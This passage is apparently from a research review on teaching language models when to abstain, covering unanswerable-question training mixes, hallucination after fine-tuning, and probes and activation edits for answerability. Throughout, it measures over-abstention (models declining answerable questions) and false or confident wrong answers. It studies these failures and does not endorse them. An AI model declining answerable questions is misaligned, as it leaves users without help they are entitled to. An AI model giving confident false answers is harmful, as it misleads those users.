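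Each group of models did well on the kind of question it was trained on and badly on the other. An unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 question may differ from an answerable one by a single phrase, such as "decimal digits" in place of "large numbers". Models trained on mismatched question-paragraph pairs probably learned to detect when a paragraph is about something else, which doesn't help when only a phrase has been swapped.

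On HotpotQA, training on the mismatched pairs improved results on both kinds of question, so more caution can't explain the gain. On Natural Questions, it nearly halved the false-answer rate and lowered F1 slightly, though results varied widely across the six models.

Training on mismatched pairs also made a model more sensitive to spelling mistakes. With up to four misspelled words in each answerable SQuAD question, F1 fell by about 20 points for a model trained only on answerable questions, 29 points for one trained on SQuAD 2.0 and 54 points for one trained on mismatched pairs. The first model cannot abstain, so its drop comes entirely from worse answers. The extra drop in the other two probably comes from over-abstention, perhaps because a misspelled keyword looks like one missing from the paragraph.

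### The share of unanswerable examples

*Extracting Psychological Indicators Using Question Answering* (Pavlović, 2023) is an early test of the training mix. The model had to find the sentence in a Reddit comment that points to a given personality trait, or report that there is none. It had already trained on SQuAD 2.0, and Pavlović trained it further on three different mixes.

| Unanswerable share of training data | F1 on answerable questions | False-answer rate | Overall F1 |
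|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 24% | 77 |
| 33% | 84 | 17% | 83 |
| 66% | 72 | 7% | 87 |

The 66% mix has the highest overall score because 73% of the validation questions were unanswerable. By the identity given earlier, it beats the 33% mix only if more than about 54% of the questions are unanswerable, and Pavlović preferred the 33% mix for its balance. From the 33% mix to the 66% mix, exact match and F1 on answerable questions fell by about the same proportion (13% and 14%). That suggests the model lost whole answers, most likely by abstaining too often, rather than copying answers less precisely. The 20% mix did worse than the 33% mix even on answerable questions, which is hard to explain but could be chance, since each mix had only one training run.

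Shi and colleagues ran a larger test with reinforcement learning. They replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of about 40,000 mathematics problems with unanswerable versions and trained four models on each mix. A response earned 1 point if it was correct or if it said "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem, and 0 otherwise. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

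Training on data with no unanswerable problems made the models abstain less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Shi and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax. It is much larger than the one or two points that Kirichenko and colleagues measured for the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3.

The next table shows approximate averages over three unanswerable and five answerable test sets.

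| Model | Abstention on unanswerable questions, 0–1% mix | 10% mix | 50% mix | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | under 20% | 80% | 95% | 55% at 0%, 45% at 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10–20% | over 80% | over 80% | 50–53% for all mixes |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20–25% | 75% | 98% | 36% at 0%, 25% at 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 15% | 95% | 49% up to the 30% mix, 43% at 50% |

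For three of the models, a 10% share was enough for most of the gain and lowered average accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the loss as minimal, but they did not report how often the models abstained on answerable problems. Accuracy puts a low ceiling on that rate only when the test is easy. With the 10% mix, Qwen2.5-7B answered 88% of GSM8K's school problems correctly, so it abstained on at most 12% of them. It abstained on 81% of the unanswerable word problems, which shows that it could tell the two kinds apart. On Olympiad problems it got 23% right, down from 25%, and it could have abstained on most of the rest without changing its score.

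The loss of accuracy at 50% also has more than one possible cause. The unanswerable problems replaced solvable ones, so the model had half as many problems to learn mathematics from. If 13% of the edits were faulty, up to one in fifteen training problems may have had an answer even though the model was rewarded for abstaining. Adding hand-checked unanswerable problems to a fixed set of solvable ones would separate these effects from the effect of the share of unanswerable problems.

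### The same share can have opposite effects

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely learned to abstain when 10% of its training questions were unanswerable, but when 30% were, it abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions. The smaller share probably had little effect because the model almost never wrote "I don't know" at first, so it almost never earned the reward for it.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, provide stronger evidence for this explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with up to 30% unanswerable questions in the reinforcement learning data. One set of runs started from the original model, and the other from a version first trained by SFT on 5,000 searches by a stronger model. All the test questions have answers, so if world knowledge is the source, every abstention is an over-abstention.

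| Unanswerable share | Abstention, no SFT first | Accuracy, no SFT first | Abstention, SFT first | Accuracy, SFT first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

With a 30% share, one model abstained on half the questions and the other on almost none. The second model never abstained on the tests after SFT alone, so the reward probably had few abstentions to reinforce.

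The abstentions in the first set of runs were partly selective. Raising the share from 0% to 30% removed about 35 wrong answers and 17 correct ones per 100 questions. The 10% share did better, with 7 fewer wrong answers and one more correct one.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues also added examples of abstention to the SFT data. Raising their share from 10% to 30% barely changed the abstention rate, which stayed between 11% and 13%.

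Other recent studies disagree about the best share of unanswerable questions in training data. *Omni-Persona* (2026), which tests personalized assistants that handle several media, varied the ratio of answerable to unanswerable training questions from 1:0 to 1:1 for one small model. Correct abstention rose from 0.6% to 63.0%, but recall on answerable questions fell, and the paper concludes that a fairly small share of unanswerable questions gives a better trade-off than an even mix. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) recommend a balanced mix in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. They too found that more answerable data led to more false answers and more unanswerable data to more over-abstention.

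Part of the disagreement may come from scoring. Zhang, Peng and colleagues ask each question twice, once with a text that contains the answer and once with a text that lacks it, and their pairwise accuracy requires the right decision both times. A model that leans heavily towards answering or abstaining therefore scores badly. No single share can be best for every score and every starting model, so developers will have to test several.

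### Training on facts the model does not know

Training on answerable questions can also cause errors if the model doesn't know the answers. The honesty study by Yang and colleagues included an ordinary fine-tuning baseline that used the same 8,000 trivia questions as their other methods but always trained the model to give the reference answer. The model was very unlikely to have known the answers to about a quarter of the questions.

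They then tested it on 1,000 questions that the original model had answered with 100% accuracy. The baseline got 87.7% right and never abstained, so the other 12.3% were wrong. The Absolute method, which replaced the unknown answers with an apology, got 95.9% right and abstained on 8.0%. (These figures overlap because a reply that expresses ignorance but contains the right answer counts as both correct and an abstention.) At most 4.1% of its replies were wrong, so changing only the responses to unknown questions turned most of the wrong answers into correct answers or abstentions.

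The damage is somewhat smaller than the fall from 100% suggests. The original model had a perfect score, so no change could raise its accuracy, and even adding an instruction to the prompt reduced accuracy to 96.8%. That leaves about 9 points of the fall attributable to training. On tests without a perfect starting score, the baseline lost less, falling from 73.7% to 71.5% on TriviaQA and from 49.6% to 45.2% on Google queries.

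Yang and colleagues suggest that learning new facts can damage old ones because training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge teaches it to make things up. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation against two others: that the model runs out of room for facts, and that new facts interfere with similar old ones.

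Researchers trained small models on 8,000 facts each model could already recall and 8,000 it could not, then measured accuracy on held-out facts the model could also recall before training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only facts the model could already recall, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%.

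The researchers then trained the model on made-up facts about invented entities. When the entities had name-like labels, such as the fictional city "Bergadena", the model started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan, but when the labels were random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Both versions trained the model to answer questions whose answers it could not have known, so mistakes caused by a general habit of making things up should have appeared in both. The result suggests that interference between similar names is a main cause of the forgetting.

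This explains wrong answers to questions the model used to get right. Kaplan and colleagues did not measure wrong answers to questions the model had never been able to answer, and a habit of always answering could still contribute to those.

They also found two ways to limit the damage. One penalizes the model for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The other updates only the model's attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another. It preserved old knowledge about as well, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. Learning so few facts doesn't matter if the training is only meant to teach a format or when to abstain.

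### Transfer to other subjects

Shi and colleagues report that abstention learned from mathematics carries over to factual questions. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 94% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, up from 1%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99%. But they tested no answerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything except solvable mathematics problems would score just as well.

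Other studies found weaker transfer. Abstain-R1, whose reinforcement learning also used mathematics problems, improved at judging simple factual questions but barely improved on questions about Carnatic music. Zhou and colleagues trained models on questions about facts that change over time and concluded that the ability to abstain is hard to transfer to other datasets.

### Transfer in the video study

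Yoon and colleagues' video models did worse on human-written questions about new videos. Three annotators wrote the test's 100 unanswerable questions about videos from the MSR-VTT collection. VLM-RLAIF's discretion fell from 0.67 to 0.45 with SFT and from 0.64 to 0.43 with DPO, and its excessive refusal rose.

Video-LLaVA's discretion fell by similar amounts, from 0.66 to 0.43 with SFT and from 0.59 to 0.40 with DPO, although some of its published scores are inconsistent. With 100 questions, a discretion of 0.45 has a margin of error of about 0.10, so the drop for VLM-RLAIF is too large to be chance. The models still abstained far more than before training, when their discretion was zero by definition.

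The new test had different videos and different question writers, so it can't show which change caused the drop. The rise in excessive refusal is even harder to interpret, because the paper describes only the unanswerable half of the test.

The training mix may also have contributed. GPT-4 Turbo generated all of its unanswerable questions, which were about videos from two collections, while the answerable questions came from a different dataset. A model could learn to recognize the source of a question instead of checking the video. The original test would not expose this, because its answerable and unanswerable questions also came from different sources. Zhang, Peng and colleagues found that such mismatches can make models rely on signs of the source, though they studied text, not video.

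Yoon and colleagues could check for this by writing answerable questions from the original descriptions of the same videos and training a second model on those. If discretion on MSR-VTT then rose without an increase in excessive refusals, the mismatch was probably part of the problem.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) takes a finer approach, tracing the effect of individual SFT examples. It compares how abstention changes when an example is deleted, given more weight or given a different response. Yang and colleagues also changed responses when they compared reference answers with apologies, but they did so for about a quarter of the training set at once.

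## Whether the two errors need separate signals

Wrong answers and false answers could both occur because the model was unsure and answered anyway. A single confidence threshold, like the ones implied by the scoring rules above, would then catch both. The radiology study gave weak evidence against this, since models that copied answers accurately from a report were no less likely to give false answers about it. A better test compares both errors on the same set of questions.

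### Correct, wrong and unanswerable

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, ran this test on SelfAware with five small models from 2024. Each model answered 240 or 300 questions, half of them unanswerable. Wagner sorted the questions into three groups: answered correctly, answered wrongly and unanswerable. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right.

Wagner then compared two signals. The first, output confidence, combines the probability a model gives to the words of its answer with how spread out its probabilities are for the first word. The second is the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the question, before it answers. For each signal, Wagner trained one simple classifier to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict whether the question was answerable. A classifier trained on activations is called a probe.

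The scores are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen answerable question higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Signal and what it predicts | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, correctness | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
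| Confidence, answerability | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Activations, correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Activations, answerability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Confidence usually predicted fairly well whether an answer was correct, but it was a poor predictor of whether the question was answerable. This is partly because the models were inaccurate. Gemma was about as confident in its wrong answers to answerable questions as in its answers to unanswerable ones, and clearly more confident in its correct answers. Most answers to answerable questions were wrong, so confidence on those questions as a group was similar to confidence on unanswerable ones. Confidence would probably detect unanswerable questions better in a more accurate model.

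Models may still be ignoring low confidence in both cases, but these results show that confidence barely distinguishes the two errors, while the probe does. On the probe's answerability scale, Gemma's correct answers averaged 0.90, its wrong answers 0.86 and the unanswerable questions −0.90. The training labels could have caused this, because they put correct and wrong answers in the same class. But when Wagner excluded all wrongly answered questions from the training data, the probe still separated them from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

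### What the wording gives away

A classifier that uses only which words a SelfAware question contains, without any language model, predicts answerability with an AUROC of 0.87. The dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, so they differ in vocabulary and subject. A probe could therefore score 0.98 largely by detecting these differences.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) got a score of 0.94 from word counts on both SelfAware and KUQ, which have similar designs. A word classifier trained on either dataset scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other, so a probe that transfers between them could be relying on the same verbal cues.

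Asking the model directly also recovers some of the signal. When Wagner asked the models whether they could correctly answer each question, the probability of "yes" predicted answerability with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models.

CREPE, a collection of real questions from one Reddit forum, is a harder test. About a quarter of its questions rest on a false assumption. Wagner used 500 questions with a false assumption and 500 without.

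| Signal | AUROC on CREPE, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| Words of the question | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |

The internal signal was still the best of these, but it was much weaker than on SelfAware. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a d′ of 2.9 and one of 0.71 to a d′ of 0.8. Wagner also set thresholds meant to keep the false-answer rate on CREPE below 15%. Four of the five models passed the statistical check, but they would have answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions, and an over-abstention rate of at least 75% would make most assistants useless.

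Confidence can also detect some unanswerable questions. In the one model tested, it detected questions about invented countries with an AUROC of 0.90, because the unfamiliar names lowered the model's confidence.

Even a weak probe can improve on an instruction alone. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of the false premises in 120 questions that contained one. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. Wagner then gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe scored as most suspicious, and the rates fell to 42% and 14%. Wagner reports that this roughly triples precision, but with equal numbers of false and sound premises, the share of challenges aimed at a false premise rose from 56% to 75%.

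### Separate limits on the two errors

Wagner used the two signals to build a policy with two thresholds. The system answers only if the probe's answerability score and the output confidence are both high enough. One part of the data sets the thresholds, and a second part checks them against two limits:

- The system may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions.
- It may release at most 50% of the wrong answers that the model would otherwise give.

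A small sample could understate the true violation rates, so Wagner calculated an upper bound on each and certified a policy only if both bounds were within the limits. The procedure gives 90% confidence that both limits hold. A third part of the data shows how many correct answers the policy keeps.

| Policy | Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers kept | Certified? | Qwen2.5 14B, correct answers kept | Certified? |
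|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 5 of 16 | Yes | 7 of 17 | No |
| Answerability only | 7 of 16 | Yes | 6 of 17 | Yes |
| Both signals in one score | 13 of 16 | Yes | 8 of 17 | No |
| Two thresholds | 12 of 16 | Yes | 8 of 17 | Yes |

At 8 billion parameters, using both signals kept about twice as many correct answers as using either one alone. Merging the signals into one score worked about as well as giving them separate thresholds, and also met both limits. At 14 billion, the paper's text says only the two-threshold policy was certified, but its tables show that the answerability threshold alone was certified too. The two policies differ by two correct answers out of 17.

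The two-threshold policy failed certification on the three other models. For Gemma and Qwen2.5 7B, the bounds on wrong answers were 52% and 60%, above the limit of 50%. For Qwen2.5 3B, the bound on false answers was 16%, just over the limit of 15%. Repeated on 100 random splits of the data, the whole procedure certified the policy 68 times for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 18 to 32 times for the three smaller models. The 50% limit on wrong answers is also very loose. With limits of 30% or 20%, the policy failed on every model, partly because the check used only about 20 wrong answers.

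### Editing the activations

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Researchers test whether a signal affects behaviour by changing the activations while the model runs and seeing whether it abstains more or less often.

Lavi and colleagues subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, then scored each question's answerability by its position along the resulting direction. On average, this score detected almost as large a share of unanswerable questions on new datasets as on the one it came from, while a trained classifier lost about 30% of its recall. With a recalibrated threshold, the score reached an F1 of 71% to 79% on SelfAware but only 59% to 62% on CREPE.

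The direction clearly controls abstention. Adding enough of it to the activations made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it lowered the rates to 19.4% and 2.0%.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, matched mathematics and code problems that are impossible by rule, such as dividing by zero, with solvable ones. Across 11 models, a single direction separated the two kinds with an average AUROC of 0.94, yet the models often answered the impossible problems. Prompt length couldn't explain the result, and the same method separated hard from easy problems with an AUROC of only 0.61.

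The direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that controls refusals of harmful requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.09 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Du and Hu conclude that models have an internal signal for impossibility but that safety training hasn't connected it to refusal.

The editing results varied by model. In Mistral-7B, the share of solvable problems the model treated as invalid was 33 to 35 percentage points higher after adding the direction than after adding a random one. After subtracting the direction, the model answered 38 to 44 points more of the impossible problems it had previously flagged. Neither edit worked for Qwen3-14B on mathematics. On questions from SQuAD 2.0, adding the direction had an effect of only 4 to 24 points, and the effect of subtracting it could not be measured because the unedited models almost never abstained.

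*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* compares two of the model's scores just before the first word of its response: the score for its most likely opening of an answer and the score for its most likely opening of an abstention, such as "I don't know". Across ten models and three datasets, the difference predicted answerability with an average AUROC of 0.81. This difference comes from the model's output, so the output holds more information about answerability than ordinary confidence does. Still, the answer opening scored higher on 11% to 41% of the unanswerable questions.

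The study traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining tend to act in later layers, often too weakly to reverse the decision. The next table gives averages over the ten models. The false-answer rate in the last row is calculated from the published accuracy, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

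| Change | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% | 1.0 |
| Strengthen components that favour abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% | 1.1 |
| Strengthen components that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% | 1.0 |
| Let a trained classifier read the components and decide | about 24.5% | 12.7% | 1.8 |

Strengthening either group only made the model more or less cautious. But the classifier improved the decision, so the components contain information that the model does not use. Some of that information may be specific to the training datasets, since the gain in accuracy fell from 12.2 points to 6.9 on two datasets the classifier was not trained on.

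Whether a model acts on the signal can depend on the prompt. *TRAPSBench* (2026) edited the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about visual material, to push it towards abstention. On questions that had enough evidence, this raised the abstention rate from 0% to 1% under a standard prompt and from 11% to 54% under a prompt that guided the model.

Unlike these four studies, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) examined wrong answers to answerable questions. It tested three models on PopQA, where every question has an answer. It classed a wrong answer as uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if the model repeated it in at least four. Pushing the activations towards "unknown" raised the share of uncertain errors that became abstentions by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with only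 2 to 5 points for confident errors. Many wrong answers may therefore occur because models answer despite low confidence, but this doesn't explain the confident errors.

### A signal of unanswerability or of the dataset?

Probes may detect only the topic, wording or source of a question. Matching questions on these features doesn't fully rule this out, because the feature a probe detects may be part of what makes the question unanswerable, such as a zero after a division sign.

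Kamiński and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the sceptic. They tested probes on two datasets of closely matched pairs, SUM (edited mathematics problems) and MuSiQue (in which a needed paragraph has been swapped for a similar one). Word counts scored 0.24 and 0.48, no better than chance, while the probes scored at least 0.44 higher. On SelfAware, the researchers removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict, and the probes still scored 0.81 to 0.92.

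However, these probes did not detect unanswerability in general. They transferred well between the two mathematics datasets (0.77 to 0.97) and between the two datasets with passages (0.77 to 0.90). But probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM. When users supplied information gradually over a conversation, probes did about as well as word counts at detecting when the model had enough to answer. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) likewise found that uncertainty probes lose accuracy on new datasets, especially when the task changes.

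How the questions are built also affects editing. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared directions from separately collected datasets with directions from pairs of questions that differ in one phrase, such as the name of a real or an invented novel. Directions from the matched pairs changed abstention more strongly, which suggests that the others had picked up irrelevant differences between datasets. But even the better directions increased over-abstention.

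Dataset features probably explain much of the probes' 0.98 on SelfAware, but not everything that probes detect. A more decisive test would pair real questions that contain a false assumption with versions that correct only that assumption. The corrected versions would need short, checkable answers so that researchers could count wrong answers too. If a probe trained on other data still worked on these pairs where word counts failed, dataset features would be unlikely to explain its success.

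Showing that the two errors have separate causes would also require editing. If they do, changing the answerability signal should lower the false-answer rate and leave over-abstention and attempted accuracy about the same. If all three rates changed together, a general tendency to answer would be the simpler explanation. None of the editing studies above reports all three rates for the same set of questions.
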